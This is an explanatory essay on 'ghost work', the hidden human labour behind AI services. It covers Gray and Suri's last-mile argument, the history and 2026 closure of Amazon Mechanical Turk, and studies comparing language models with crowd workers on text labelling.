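# Ghost work and the last mile of automation: why people still do part of the work

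## What ghost work and the last mile are

Ghost work is paid human work inside a service whose users believe that software does it. The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, both at Microsoft's research arm, coined the term. They argued that such work persists because each task engineers automate uncovers another that machines cannot yet do. The "last mile" of automation, the gap between what a person and a computer can do, may therefore never close.

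Gray and Suri (2019), in their book *Ghost Work*, give the example of a driver in Chicago who works for Uber, the ride-hailing company. He shaves off his beard, and the next morning he takes the selfie that Uber uses to check drivers' identity. It does not match the bearded photograph on file, so Uber's software suspends his account without his knowing, while a passenger is already waiting for him. In Hyderabad, India, a woman at her kitchen table accepts a job through CrowdFlower, a firm that sells access to a large pool of online workers. She sees two photographs side by side and a timer running down. The eyes and dimples match, so she clicks "okay", and the driver's account reopens as he pulls up to the kerb. She earns nothing if the timer runs out before she answers, or if her answer fails a review that Uber pays someone else to do.

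The driver, the passenger and the worker are imaginary. Gray and Suri never saw anyone do this check, and they based the scene on the time they spent with workers like the woman in Hyderabad. The check itself is real, and Uber introduced it in 2016. According to the book, it happens at one in every 100 Uber pickups in the United States, or roughly 13,000 times a day.

The request goes from Uber to the worker's kitchen table through an application programming interface (API), which defines the instructions one program accepts from another and what each instruction does. Programmers ordinarily use APIs to make computers do things. Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace that operated from 2005 to 2026, gave them an API with only slightly different instructions, which sent tasks to people and paid them automatically. Using either kind of API is much the same for the programmer, who sends a request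 and gets back an answer.

Crowd work is work that companies split into tasks and offer online, through such an interface or a website, to a large pool of people whom they pay by the task. A microtask is a crowd-work task that takes seconds or minutes. Many microtasks produce a label, an answer attached to an item, which engineers use to train or check a system. For example, to find pictures of camelback couches, a search engine needs at least a few hundred pictures that people have labelled "camelback couch". One labeller, a stay-at-home father whom Gray and Suri call Justin, had to look up what a camelback couch was before he could start. Irani (2015), in *The cultural work of microwork*, describes how buyers usually decide which label is right. They give the same item to several workers and take the majority answer as the truth.

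The term "ghost work" is used loosely. The legal scholar Matt Bodie, reviewing the book for Jotwell in 2019, noted that Gray and Suri at times include all sorts of platform workers, although the term mainly refers to the unseen people who support AI. The broader use affects estimates of how many people do ghost work. The book's best estimate, from a 2016 Pew Research Center survey, is around 20 million Americans. But in *Ghost Work Reader's Guide*, Gray and Suri describe the same 20 million as people who earned money from tasks "either offline or on". That includes couriers, who are not unseen, since customers meet them at the door. The number of people who do ghost work in the strict sense is unknown, and probably much smaller.

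### Three jobs around an AI system

Justin's labels went into a system before anyone used it, while the woman in Hyderabad stepped in when a system was already running. *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator* (Tubaro, Casilli and Coville, 2020) sorts the work by this kind of difference. The study, done in France in 2017 and 2018, used 908 questionnaires from workers on a French crowd-work platform, long interviews with workers, clients and platform owners, and the platforms' sales material. It found people preparing AI, verifying it, and standing in for it (the paper's term is "impersonation").

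Preparation means making and labelling data. Workers read short sentences aloud in French so that voice assistants would learn the accents, or circled the tomatoes in photographs of salads. One of the workers who circled tomatoes could not tell what the task was for.

Verification happens after the system is on the market. An interviewee called J. spent six months listening to recordings, mostly 3 to 15 seconds long, of people talking to a virtual assistant. She compared each recording with the assistant's automatic transcript and corrected the mistakes. Engineers then used her corrections to improve the product. The users did not know she was listening.

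Standing in means doing a task that users think software does. In the crudest cases there is no software. A start-up that claimed to draw luxury travel recommendations from its clients' social media sent the whole job to people in Madagascar. The makers of Julie Desk, an assistant that schedules meetings by email, answered every request by hand for eight months, partly to learn what they would need to program. In other cases software does most of the work and people do the rest. Humans made up to a quarter of the calls placed by Google's restaurant-booking assistant Duplex in May 2019. The Uber check falls between verifying and standing in. Tubaro and colleagues accept that the distinction is unclear whenever people correct errors in real time.

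They concluded that this work is a structural part of making AI rather than temporary support that ends once the systems are built. Their main reason is drift, the engineers' term for change over time in the cases a system handles or in the right answers to them. A system trained on last year's slang, for example, needs new examples this year. They argued that even if a method could learn without labels, someone would still have to check the results. Their conclusion holds as long as AI rests on statistical learning and investors keep funding it, and the work need not stay in the form of microtasks.

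The interviews are good evidence that these jobs existed in 2018. The claim that verification "will always have to be performed" is an inference. Somebody or something has to check the output, but it does not follow that a person must do the checking.

### How the argument developed

Gray set out the last-mile argument in 2015 in *The paradox of automation's "last mile"*, a post on the blog of the Social Media Collective, a research group she belonged to. She and Suri had by then studied crowd work for nearly two years. She described a moving frontier between what machines can and cannot solve. When machines take over a problem that only people could solve before, the people who solved it lose that work. Then a new problem appears, and engineers hire a crowd to help with it.

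Automation is hard, Gray wrote, because each solved problem leads people to notice another need that they would like machines to meet, "not because of its technical barriers." On this account, the supply of human tasks depends on what people want, and a machine that met every demand of 2015 would change what they wanted next. She also predicted that the hardest problems in automation were "several decades away (at least)" from being solved.

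In a January 2017 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, Gray and Suri kept the idea of a frontier and extended it to the past. They wrote that new human tasks had followed new machines since the machine lathe. They also gave current examples, such as the people behind the bots that answer complaints about late pizzas. They argued that markets for temporary labour appear and disappear as AI advances.

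By 2019 the last mile had been defined as the gap between what people can do and what computers can do. The paradox of automation's last mile had become the claim that the desire to eliminate human labour "always generates new tasks for humans". A paragraph earlier, the same source says only that "we can't be sure" the last mile will ever be completed, because the finish line moves as people dream up new applications. This far weaker claim is much easier to defend.

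The book also gives weight to a cause that the 2015 post had played down. New systems run into unforeseen problems and fall short of what their makers promised, and people cover the shortfall. The main example is social media, where few companies had to moderate content on a large scale before the web became mainstream. Once they did, their software could not keep up, and they hired people to look at flagged pictures. In an older example, the textile mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, paid farm families in the late 1800s to hand-finish shirt pieces too delicate for the factory machines.

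### The study, and the comparison with Go

Gray and Suri began their research in 2013 and continued it for five years. They chose the United States and India, which had the largest pools of on-demand labour, and four platforms: Mechanical Turk; the Universal Human Relevance System, which Microsoft built for its own use; LeadGenius, a start-up whose workers help companies find customers; and Amara, a nonprofit that captions and translates video. Their team interviewed more than 200 people, many of them at home, collected tens of thousands of survey responses, and ran dozens of behavioural experiments and analyses of how workers were connected.

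The study describes the workers in detail. Roughly a fifth of them do four fifths of the work, while most newcomers try a task or two and many leave. Between 46 and 71 per cent, depending on the platform, named money as their main reason for working. Only 4 per cent of those on Mechanical Turk earned more than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. The study covers the systems the workers served in much less detail. None of its methods tracked how much human help a given service needed from year to year, and because it started from four platforms where people were working, it would miss services that had stopped needing any help.

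Gray and Suri believe the need for people will last. They argue this mostly from the nature of tasks, using the board game Go as a contrast. In May 2017 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Ke Jie, the world's best Go player. Gray and Suri were not very impressed, because the rules of Go are fixed and fully written down, only the two players' moves affect the outcome, and the programmers could define winning exactly for the machine.

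Choosing a venue for a spring wedding is hard to automate. Nobody can list every attribute that makes a venue the best one, and couples would weigh the listed attributes differently. There is no set of past examples marked "best choice" for a machine to learn from, and outside events such as a hurricane can disrupt the choice. Gray and Suri find the same difficulties in recognising hate speech and in amending a tax return after a hasty reform.

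These cases require context-dependent judgement, where the right answer depends on circumstances that the task description does not list. Kala, a 43-year-old in Bangalore with a degree in electrical engineering, labelled phrases as adult content or not. When one contained "chick flick", she asked her teenage sons whether it was something one shouldn't say. In 2012, just after presidential candidate Mitt Romney used the phrase "binders full of women", Twitter needed workers to find out why a hashtag about it was suddenly climbing its list of trending topics. Earlier data could not have explained this, because the phrase had no particular meaning the week before.

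The Go comparison shows that nobody can program such judgements by writing down the rules. A machine might still learn them, because the people who make them have no complete rules either. Kala, for example, relied on two teenagers and a guess. This is the problem of tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use without being able to state it. Drift is the stronger part of the case, but it supports less than it first seems to. Gray and Suri describe a natural disaster that causes a spike in searches. People explain the spike, the software learns from their answers, and the disaster passes. Each surprise therefore needs people only for a while, and the total amount of work depends on how often surprises occur and how quickly the software learns from them.

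### Four claims, and what would test them

The last-mile argument is really four claims, and they can come apart:

1. A gap remains. At any given time, people can do some tasks in a service that software cannot.
2. Closing the gap opens another. Automating one task brings new tasks for people into being.
3. Users do not see the people who fill the gap.
4. The gap may never close.

To show that a gap remains, a study has to find that people do better than the best available software on the cases a service passes to them. Finding people at work is not enough, because a company may use them to save money. Start-ups in the French study used people because workers in Madagascar cost less than machine learning, and Tubaro and colleagues say that demand for micro-work depends on prices as well as technology. If a company removes the people and the results stay as good, there was no gap in Gray and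 Suri's sense.

If closing one gap in automation opens another, new tasks for people should follow the ones that software takes over. In image labelling, for example, workers used to draw rectangles around the objects in a photograph. When software learned to make rough outlines, the workers moved on to correcting details and marking which object each pixel belongs to. Repeated changes like this, with human hours holding up from one round to the next, would support the claim. The claim could still be true if each round employed fewer people, since it doesn't specify how many new tasks there will be, but it would matter much less. New tasks that software handled from the day they appeared would be evidence against it.

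Whether users see the workers is a separate question from how long the service will need them. The evidence on visibility comes from what users believe and what companies disclose. Even the buyers of crowd work often knew little about the people doing it. When Gray asked buyers about these workers, one replied, "Why would I want to know that!?"

The claim that the gap may never close is the hardest to test, because no finite record can refute it. Trends in the referral rate, the share of cases that an automated system passes to a person, can still support or weaken it. The claim would gain support if referral rates levelled off above zero while the underlying models improved enormously. It would lose support if rates fell to near zero in services that take open-ended requests and stayed there through several rounds of drift. Gray's 2015 forecast of "several decades" is easier to test because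 it gives a timescale. That period runs to about the mid-2040s at the earliest, so a solution to the hardest problems before then would show that she was wrong about the pace.

### The arithmetic of referral

None of the four claims says how much human work there will be. For the people who verify and stand in, that takes three numbers:

human work = volume × referral rate × time per referral

The book's figures of 13,000 checks a day and one check per 100 pickups imply about 1.3 million pickups a day. Suppose the face-matching software improves until it refers only 0.4 per cent of pickups to people, while the number of pickups triples to 3.9 million. People then do 15,600 checks a day, 20 per cent more than before, even though the referral rate has fallen by 60 per cent. The number of checks falls only if the referral rate shrinks by a larger factor than the volume grows, which here means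 to below a third of one per cent.

Time per referral also matters, because software usually learns to handle the easy cases first. Gray and Suri do not say how long a photograph check takes. The table assumes 30 seconds, rising to 60 seconds once only the hard cases are left.

| | Pickups a day | Referral rate | Checks a day | Time per check | Human hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The book's figures | 1.3 million | 1% | 13,000 | 30 seconds | 108 |
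| Better software, triple volume | 3.9 million | 0.4% | 15,600 | 30 seconds | 130 |
| Better still, only hard cases left | 3.9 million | 0.2% | 7,800 | 60 seconds | 130 |

The last row is realistic. In the French study, labeling an image with a category cost one or two cents, drawing a rectangle on it cost less than ten cents, and marking it pixel by pixel cost a few dollars.

The referral rate is also different from the error rate. Julie Desk's software got about 80 per cent of meeting requests right by itself, but the company had a person approve every reply before it went out, so the error rate was about 20 per cent and the referral rate was 100 per cent. A company can therefore cut its human work sharply without better AI, by deciding to trust the software more, and it can also keep people on long after errors have become rare.

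In general, the amount of human work could rise or fall. It can rise for some years if volume grows faster than the referral rate falls, but Uber cannot triple its pickups for ever, and the rate could in principle fall to a hundredth or a thousandth of what it was. The formula also leaves out preparation, which depends less on how many people use a system than on how often its makers build a new one or retrain it after drift.

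### Related accounts

Several other scholars noticed the same workers and explained their role differently. In an article published before the last-mile argument had its name, Irani argued that Mechanical Turk let the programmers who bought labour there think of themselves as innovators while others did the dull work. Instead of managing thousands of temporary staff, a programmer writes a few lines of code and gets back a spreadsheet that identifies each worker only by a string of letters and numbers. Companies also have a financial reason to keep the workers out of sight, because investors value software companies more highly than labour companies. Irani reports that one investor told an industry panel he had hoped he was buying a software company. Gray and Suri argue that people do this work because the software falls short, and Irani adds reasons to keep them out of sight that would remain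 even if it fell short less often.

Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi introduced the word heteromation in *Heteromation and its (dis)contents*. Their *From Form to Content* (2018) defines it as an arrangement that puts people on the margins of machines, where they work for little or no reward. The category is far wider than ghost work. *Automation and Heteromation* (Nardi and Ekbia, 2017) includes shoppers who scan their own groceries, players of online games and writers of customer reviews. Most of these people know they are doing something, and nobody pays them, and both facts place them outside ghost work. Ekbia and Nardi also explain the work differently. They hold that companies have found a way to get labour almost free, which gives them a reason to use people whether or not a machine could do the job. Nemer and Sobral (2025), in *Artificial intelligence as heteromation*, have since applied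 the idea to the people who label data and check facts for current AI systems.

The sociologist Antonio Casilli, who co-wrote the French study, gives the boldest of these accounts. Casilli (2021), in *Waiting for robots*, groups Uber drivers, microworkers and ordinary social media users as "digital labour", because they all produce data that platforms use, partly to automate. On this view, someone who picks out the traffic lights in a website's "prove you are human" test is labelling images without pay. His book of the same name appeared in French in 2019, and an English edition with new material on generative AI followed in January 2025. Casilli (2025), in *My New Book 'Waiting for Robots' Is Out Now*, says the book demonstrates that AI "will continue to require human labor to function". In their more careful passages, Gray and Suri say only that nobody can be sure the need will end.

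Casilli's estimate of this workforce needs the same care as Gray and Suri's 20 million. In *The myth of automation*, a 2025 interview, Arets quotes him as estimating that there are roughly 150 million data workers worldwide, and rising. In the 2021 paper, microworkers were only "a sizable portion" of some 160 million online workers of every kind, so the 150 million is better read as an upper limit than as a count.

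## Amazon Mechanical Turk, 2005 to 2026

Mechanical Turk, the marketplace where Justin and Kala did their labelling, is a good first test of the four claims because its history is complete. Amazon opened it in 2005, when software was poor at recognising objects in photographs, and closed it on 30 September 2026. Software now does much of the work Amazon built the marketplace for. The last-mile argument depends on whether new work replaced that work, and whether the same people got it.

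### Why Amazon built it

The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) traces the service to Amazon's need for people to label the data in its own online store, citing a 2007 New York Times report. Amazon then sold the same arrangement to others. In the Mechanical Turk *FAQs*, it wrote that people were still far better than computers at some jobs, including recognising the objects in pictures and videos, spotting duplicate records, transcribing audio and looking up details. Before the service existed, it wrote, businesses hired large temporary workforces for such jobs or left them undone.

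Amazon Mechanical Turk is named after a chess-playing "automaton" that Wolfgang von Kempelen built in 1769. He opened its cabinet to show audiences the gears, but a chess master was hiding inside. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the service "artificial artificial intelligence" because it imitated AI, with people supplying answers that seemed to come from a program.

Requesters, as Amazon calls the buyers, therefore knew that people did the work. The users of their products usually did not, and the definition of ghost work refers to those users.

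### From request to payment

Amazon called each task a Human Intelligence Task, or HIT. A requester could post HITs through a website or have a program send them through the API. AWS's *Using the Amazon Mechanical Turk Workforce*, a guide from Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud-computing business, lists what the program had to specify:

- the price a worker would get for each task
- how many workers would answer for each item
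- how long a worker could hold a task, and how long the task stayed on offer
- a declaration that the data contained no personal information, without which the job failed

Labelling 10,000 photographs cost $900 plus Amazon's fee when three workers labelled each photograph at three cents an answer. AWS recommended more workers per item for complex jobs and had software that merged their answers into one label.

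Requesters could also limit a job to workers with a particular qualification. Workers could not apply for the "Masters" qualification. Amazon awarded it using statistical models based on how often requesters had approved a worker's answers, how long the worker had been on the site and how varied the work had been.

A worker looked through the HITs open to them and accepted one, which started a timer. If the time ran out, the task went back on the list for someone else. After the worker submitted an answer, the requester had 30 days to approve or reject it. Under Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, a rejection cancelled the payment. Requesters promised not to reject work without good cause, but Amazon took no responsibility for disputes. A worker who objected could write to the requester, but this revealed the worker's name and email address, and the requester might not reply.

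The agreement also gave the requester ownership of an answer as soon as the worker had done the task. On that wording, a requester who refused to pay still owned the answer. Amazon could keep the tasks and answers and use them to improve its machine-learning products. Workers were independent contractors, with no sick leave, insurance or compensation for injury.

### What the work paid

These rules make the advertised price of a task a poor guide to earnings. Roughly,

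hourly pay = price per task × share approved × 3,600 ÷ (seconds working + seconds searching)

A five-cent task that takes 30 seconds pays $6 an hour for time spent on the task itself. If finding each task takes another 15 seconds and requesters reject one answer in 20, the worker earns $3.80 an hour. A rejection also lowered the worker's approval rate, which the Masters qualification depended on, so it could keep the worker from getting better jobs later.

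For their 2018 paper *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Kotaro Hara and colleagues recorded 2,676 workers doing 3.8 million tasks and found a median wage of about $2 an hour. Four per cent earned more than the federal minimum wage, the same share that Gray and Suri give. The average requester paid more than $11 an hour, but lower-paying requesters posted far more work. The results depended on how the researchers counted unpaid time, which workers spent searching for tasks, doing tasks that requesters then rejected, or starting tasks they never submitted.

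In 2016 the Pew Research Center instead asked workers what they earned. More than half reported earning less than the federal minimum wage, according to *What the End of Amazon’s MTurk Tells Us About Today’s AI Race*, an In These Times article by the worker and organiser Krista Pawloski. Self-reports are less exact than recorded work, because few workers will have timed their searches for tasks. Both studies describe the mid-2010s, so they don't show what the work paid in the marketplace's last years.

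Workers in the United States could have their earnings sent to a bank account, while workers elsewhere got Amazon gift cards unless Amazon had made them eligible for transfers to a US account.

### How the tasks changed

Pawloski began in 2008, while on maternity leave, by tagging photographs with as many keywords as she could. For a picture of a cloud, these included "sky", "daylight" and "atmosphere". Later she marked brick kilns in satellite images, to help an AI system track child-labour violations. One job had her say "Hey Google" into a microphone 72 times. Requesters used pseudonyms, so she could only guess whom she was working for, though in that case the phrase pointed to Google. She also recalls moderation jobs that showed workers hundreds of disturbing images, including beheadings, to train YouTube's software.

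Universities also ran surveys and experiments on the site, and academic researchers used it to label ImageNet, the photograph collection behind much of the progress in image recognition. Amazon Mechanical Turk's home page featured two customers. One, a food-data business, had workers gather information from menus and websites. The other, a research organisation called the Allen Institute for AI, used them to build datasets for teaching models common sense.

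In 2018 Amazon began promoting the Mechanical Turk workforce to customers of SageMaker, its machine-learning service. Customers could use these workers through two SageMaker tools, Ground Truth for labelling training data and Augmented AI for reviewing a model's output. With Augmented AI, a company could buy a standard component for referring cases to people.

The sequence from tagging clouds to teaching common sense fits Gray's picture of a moving frontier, in which requesters brought harder tasks to the same marketplace as software learned the earlier ones. But these examples don't show how much of each kind of work there was or whether total hours fell.

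### What workers built in reply

Requesters could see a worker's approval rate, but Amazon gave workers no comparable way to judge requesters. In 2008 two students, Six Silberman and Lily Irani (who later wrote about microwork), built Turkopticon as a class project to fill this gap. Workers used it to rate requesters and warn each other about bad ones. It grew into a worker-run organisation. Pawloski writes that by 2026 it held more than half a million reviews and had in recent years helped over 1,000 people overturn mistaken suspensions.

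Suspensions were a constant problem. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) describes faulty algorithms that suspended accounts, and a security rule that could ban people for sharing an internet address, even within one household. Kauffman turned to the site in 2015, when illness forced her to work from home, and became an organiser in 2020. Turkopticon's organisers took workers' complaints to Amazon's staff and proposed fixes. They could share information and press for reinstatement, but they could not decide whether work was rejected or an account was closed.

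### The closure

On 30 June 2026 AWS announced that Mechanical Turk would stop taking new customers on 30 July. Amazon put a notice on the site telling existing users that the change would not affect them. On 25 August, news spread that the marketplace would close altogether on 30 September. Kauffman writes that only a fraction of users saw the banner, and that most of the workers she came across heard the news from each other. Amazon emailed them two days later.

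They had about five weeks. When AWS retires a service it typically gives customers 12 months, according to AWS's *Services in Sunset*.

According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026), requesters had until 30 October to approve or reject finished work, after which Amazon approved it automatically. In November, Amazon extended workers' deadline for confirming their payment details to the end of the month. The closure removed Mechanical Turk workers as an option in Ground Truth and Augmented AI.

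Existing customers can still use the two tools, but AWS has closed both to new customers, according to its *Use input and output data* and *Prerequisites to Using Augmented AI*. Amazon no longer supplies the crowd, so the remaining customers have to bring their own staff or hire a labelling company.

### Why it closed

The only reason Amazon gave was that it had made the decision "following an assessment". Four explanations have circulated in the press and among workers, and a fifth comes from what else AWS dropped at the same time.

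The most obvious explanation for the closure is that AI took over simple data work. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) makes this connection, while noting that AWS gave no specific reason. The explanation fits the evidence well, though that doesn't prove AI was the cause. Object recognition and transcription were on Amazon's list of things people did better, and in experiments language models have matched the site's workers on some kinds of text labelling. But according to Pawloski, some insurance and travel companies still relied on the marketplace in August 2026, several years after capable language models became cheap, and were looking for another platform. She would be more likely to hear from companies that still wanted people than from those that had quietly switched to a model.

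A second explanation is that requesters could no longer be sure the answers came from people. A 2023 Swiss study estimated that up to 46 per cent of workers on the task it examined were using AI models. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* argues that this undermined the site as a source of human data. That would matter a great deal to a researcher running a survey but less to a company that only wanted its products categorised correctly, though such a company could save money by buying the model's answers directly. Amazon had long worried about automated answers, so it banned scripts and, partly to stop them, capped the number of HITs a worker could do in a day. How many requesters left over data quality is unknown.

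Competition is a better-supported explanation. Pawloski, who worked on the site for 18 years, says that Outlier, Appen, Mercor, Telus and Prolific took market share while Amazon quietly pulled back. The Decoder reports that AI laboratories now tend to use firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI, whose vetted experts can handle difficult cases. Mechanical Turk was suited to simpler work. For example, Ground Truth customers had to use other workers to label video frames or 3D point clouds, the kind of data laser scanners produce.

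In December 2021 Amazon tried to compete for customers who wanted a more managed service by launching Ground Truth Plus, which ran the labelling workforce for them. AWS's *Introducing Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth Plus* (2021) promised to cut costs by up to 40 per cent. Amazon ended the service on 30 June 2026, three months before it closed the crowd marketplace, so the managed service did not replace the crowd. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s Mechanical Turk service now on life support* (2026) suggested that Ground Truth had made Mechanical Turk unnecessary, but Ground Truth stopped taking new customers on the same day.

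Workers most often blame the site's decline on neglect. One wrote on Reddit that it had been "dead" for years, and others complained of accounts closed at random. The copyright line on the home page still read 2005–2018 when Amazon announced the end. Neglect can explain why a marketplace shrinks, but not why Amazon would neglect this one. Amazon might have stopped investing because rivals were winning, because it expected AI models to take over the work, or because the business was too small to bother with.

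The last possibility fits the wider set of closures. *Here is a summary of AWS service terminations and maintenance mode transitions* (2026), from the Japanese cloud-services company Classmethod, lists about 20 services and features that AWS closed to new customers in the same announcement. Most, including a simple directory service and a debugging tool, had nothing to do with human labour. An explanation specific to crowd work would be more convincing if Mechanical Turk had been the only service affected. But the list also includes Ground Truth and Augmented AI, and Ground Truth Plus ended that day. Amazon retreated from the whole business of selling human answers, which ordinary tidying explains less well.

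Most likely, rivals and underinvestment shrank the marketplace, and a broader round of cuts then ended it. AI probably contributed by taking over some tasks and making the answers to others less reliable, but there is not enough public evidence to tell how much.

### Where the work went

Amazon named no replacement. Many workers had already moved to competing platforms, where Turkopticon had begun to help people as well, but Pawloski knew people who were still working on Mechanical Turk more or less full time when the news came. Amazon has never said how many workers were left. Its often-quoted figure of more than 500,000 workers comes from its documentation and doesn't show how many were active. The active number was probably much smaller, since Gray and Suri found that about a fifth of workers did most of the work.

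The Next Web reports, without giving figures, that the market for labelled data has grown and that firms now sell curated workforces and expert annotation instead of tasks at a few cents each. Even if that is right, spending can grow while the number of people employed falls. A hypothetical buyer who replaces 20 people at $3 an hour with two experts at $60 an hour doubles its spending and cuts its workforce by nine tenths. The Next Web and The Decoder both describe a shift from cheap crowds to costly experts. Without counts of tasks or hours across platforms in 2025 and 2026, nobody can tell from spending alone whether microtasks are disappearing or have only moved elsewhere.

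### The four claims

Requesters were still paying people when Mechanical Turk closed, but by the test set out earlier, that isn't enough to show that a gap remained, because requesters may have stayed for the price or out of habit. If nearly half the workers on a task could use a model and still get paid, then at least some of that work no longer needed a person.

The claim that closing one gap opens another holds up better. Specialist firms now pay people to judge cases that models handle poorly, work that few requesters wanted in 2005. But the new work requires credentials that much of the old crowd lacks. Someone who tagged clouds while on maternity leave may not qualify to check a model's chemistry. Gray's 2015 version of the argument allowed for this, since she did not claim that the same people would do the new work. Survey work is the most likely exception, because former Mechanical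 Turk workers can answer questionnaires on Prolific without special training. The number who have done so is unknown.

On visibility, Mechanical Turk went further than the claim requires, because pseudonyms also hid many requesters from the workers.

The history also bears on whether the gap will ever close. In about two decades, software became able to do most ordinary object recognition and transcription, two of the four jobs Amazon gave as reasons for building the marketplace. Particular gaps can therefore close within a working life. Whether people keep finding new ones is a separate question, best examined through the simplest work the crowd did, where models have competed with people directly.

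## Can a model replace the crowd? Experiments on labelling text

Much of the crowd's simplest work was sorting short texts into categories, which a language model can now do from a written instruction, or prompt. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with crowd workers on 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about content moderation, the screening of what people post on social media. The tasks ranged from fairly easy ones, such as deciding whether a text was relevant to the subject, to harder ones, such as deciding whether a tweet favoured repealing Section 230, a central piece of US internet law, or which of fourteen ways of framing a policy it used.

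Three political science students trained for the job, a group of Mechanical Turk workers and ChatGPT all labelled texts using the same instructions. Accuracy was measured against the students' labels. The crowd workers had the Masters qualification and approval rates above 90 per cent. ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model, labelled the texts one at a time without seeing any examples. On average, it was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowd. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, about a thirtieth of the price on Mechanical Turk.

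ChatGPT was also more consistent. Two crowd workers gave the same text the same label 56 per cent of the time, two students 79 per cent, and two runs of ChatGPT 91 per cent, or 97 per cent with the randomness of its answers turned down. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy, though, since a program can make the same mistake every time. The experiment measured accuracy against the students' labels, so it could show that ChatGPT was more accurate than the crowd but not that it was more accurate than the students. The accuracy figures also cover only the texts on which two students agreed, which leaves out many of the hardest ones.

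ChatGPT correctly judged whether tweets were relevant to content moderation 70 per cent of the time for tweets from 2020 and 2021, but only 59 per cent for tweets from January 2023. It had trouble with tweets about the suspension of particular users, which Gilardi and colleagues attributed to the lack of examples in the prompt. This looks like small-scale drift, though the 2023 sample had only 339 tweets.

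The size of the gap probably depends partly on how the crowd worked. In *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback*, Groen, Dalpiaz and colleagues (2025) gave lay workers a short training and an entry test, then split the job into small steps. The workers sorted sentences from app reviews by the quality they concerned, such as security or stability. This is hard because a review that says only "app doesn't work" could fit several categories. With this preparation, the crowd performed about as well as the models, with an accuracy of 0.63 in one phase and 0.72 in the next, compared with 0.66 for the best model and 0.68 for a majority vote among models.

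### Testing whether a model may stand in

Accuracy is hard to interpret when people define the right answer and often disagree about it. A model that matches the majority 70 per cent of the time may be better or worse than one more person, who wouldn't match the majority every time either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the model with each human labeller in turn:

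1. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and so does the model.
2. The researcher sets one person aside and checks, item by item, whether that person or the model agrees more with the people who remain.
3. This gives two shares: how often the model did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both.
4. The researcher subtracts an allowance from the person's share, because people cost more. It is 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled labellers and 0.2 for experts. The model wins if its share is still higher by more than chance would explain.
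5. The researcher repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests at once. A model that wins against at least half of them passes.

Suppose the model does at least as well as a crowd worker on 85 of 100 items, and the worker does at least as well as the model on 80. The test subtracts an allowance of 0.10 from the worker's 0.80, so the model wins by 0.85 to 0.70. Because of the allowance, a model slightly worse than the people can also pass if there are enough items. The allowance is largest for experts, whose judgement costs the most.

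Calderon and colleagues tried six models from 2024 on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one model passed with some prompt. But the results varied between aspects of the same job. In scoring photographs of skin lesions, the models passed on colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. In judging the emotional support that chatbots gave to queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the ten aspects. The models often failed on aspects that needed more emotional intelligence or understanding of context.

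### Newer models, and where they fail

The test only works if the same people label every item, which crowds rarely do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It takes three human labels for each item, swaps one for the model's, and measures whether agreement falls. To pass, the model may by default raise disagreement by at most a tenth. The method seems to pick out the right models. On a set of photographs with known answers, where people were right 94 per cent of the time, nine combinations of model and prompt did at least as well. Eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

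They then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With its best prompt, a model passed in 95 of 201 pairings of model and dataset, or 47 per cent. A buyer could do better than that average, because 11 of the 18 were small models that anyone can download. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets, while two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 passed on 8 and 9 of the 17 they could attempt. Stronger models were on sale by the time the paper appeared in November 2026, so some of the failures may be out of date.

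The dataset mattered more than the model. Every model passed when judging the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed on four other datasets, including ones on persuasion, hate speech and loneliness. Hate speech is the sort of contested category that Gray and Suri expected to be hard. The loneliness result is more surprising, because people hardly disagreed about the labels. Their agreement was 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and swapping in the best model's labels cut it to 0.61. So human disagreement can't be the only reason a task is hard for a model.

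Passing the test means very little when people hardly agree with each other. In several datasets, people chose which of two machine-made outputs they preferred, and they agreed barely more often than chance. Replacing one person with a model does no harm there, but only because there was little agreement to lose. In simulations, even random answers began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is 0.2 or higher.

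A model can also pass the test overall while representing a group of people badly. One dataset contains people's judgements of whether chatbot conversations were safe, along with the raters' age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when tested against all the raters together, but only Google's small Gemma 3 12B passed in each of 13 groups tested separately. Gemini 3.1 Pro and both versions of GPT-5.6 failed among Latinx raters. These results are about differences among raters, so they don't show how well the models read text written in a minority dialect.

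Both tests compare a model with one batch of human labels, collected under one definition of the categories, so neither protects against drift. If a platform changes what it counts as harassment, a model's earlier pass no longer applies, and people have to label another hundred or so items to test it again.

### How labelling errors become wrong conclusions

Researchers usually want labels to make comparisons, and small labelling errors can create false differences. Suppose two parties each mention the economy in exactly 30 per cent of their posts, but a model misses slightly more of one party's references and puts that party's share at 29 per cent. With 50,000 posts from each party, the standard error of the gap, its typical error due to chance, is about 0.3 points. The one-point gap is more than three times the standard error, so the researcher would report a difference that doesn't exist.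 Labelling more posts with the model makes this mistake more likely, because it reduces the random error but not the model's bias.

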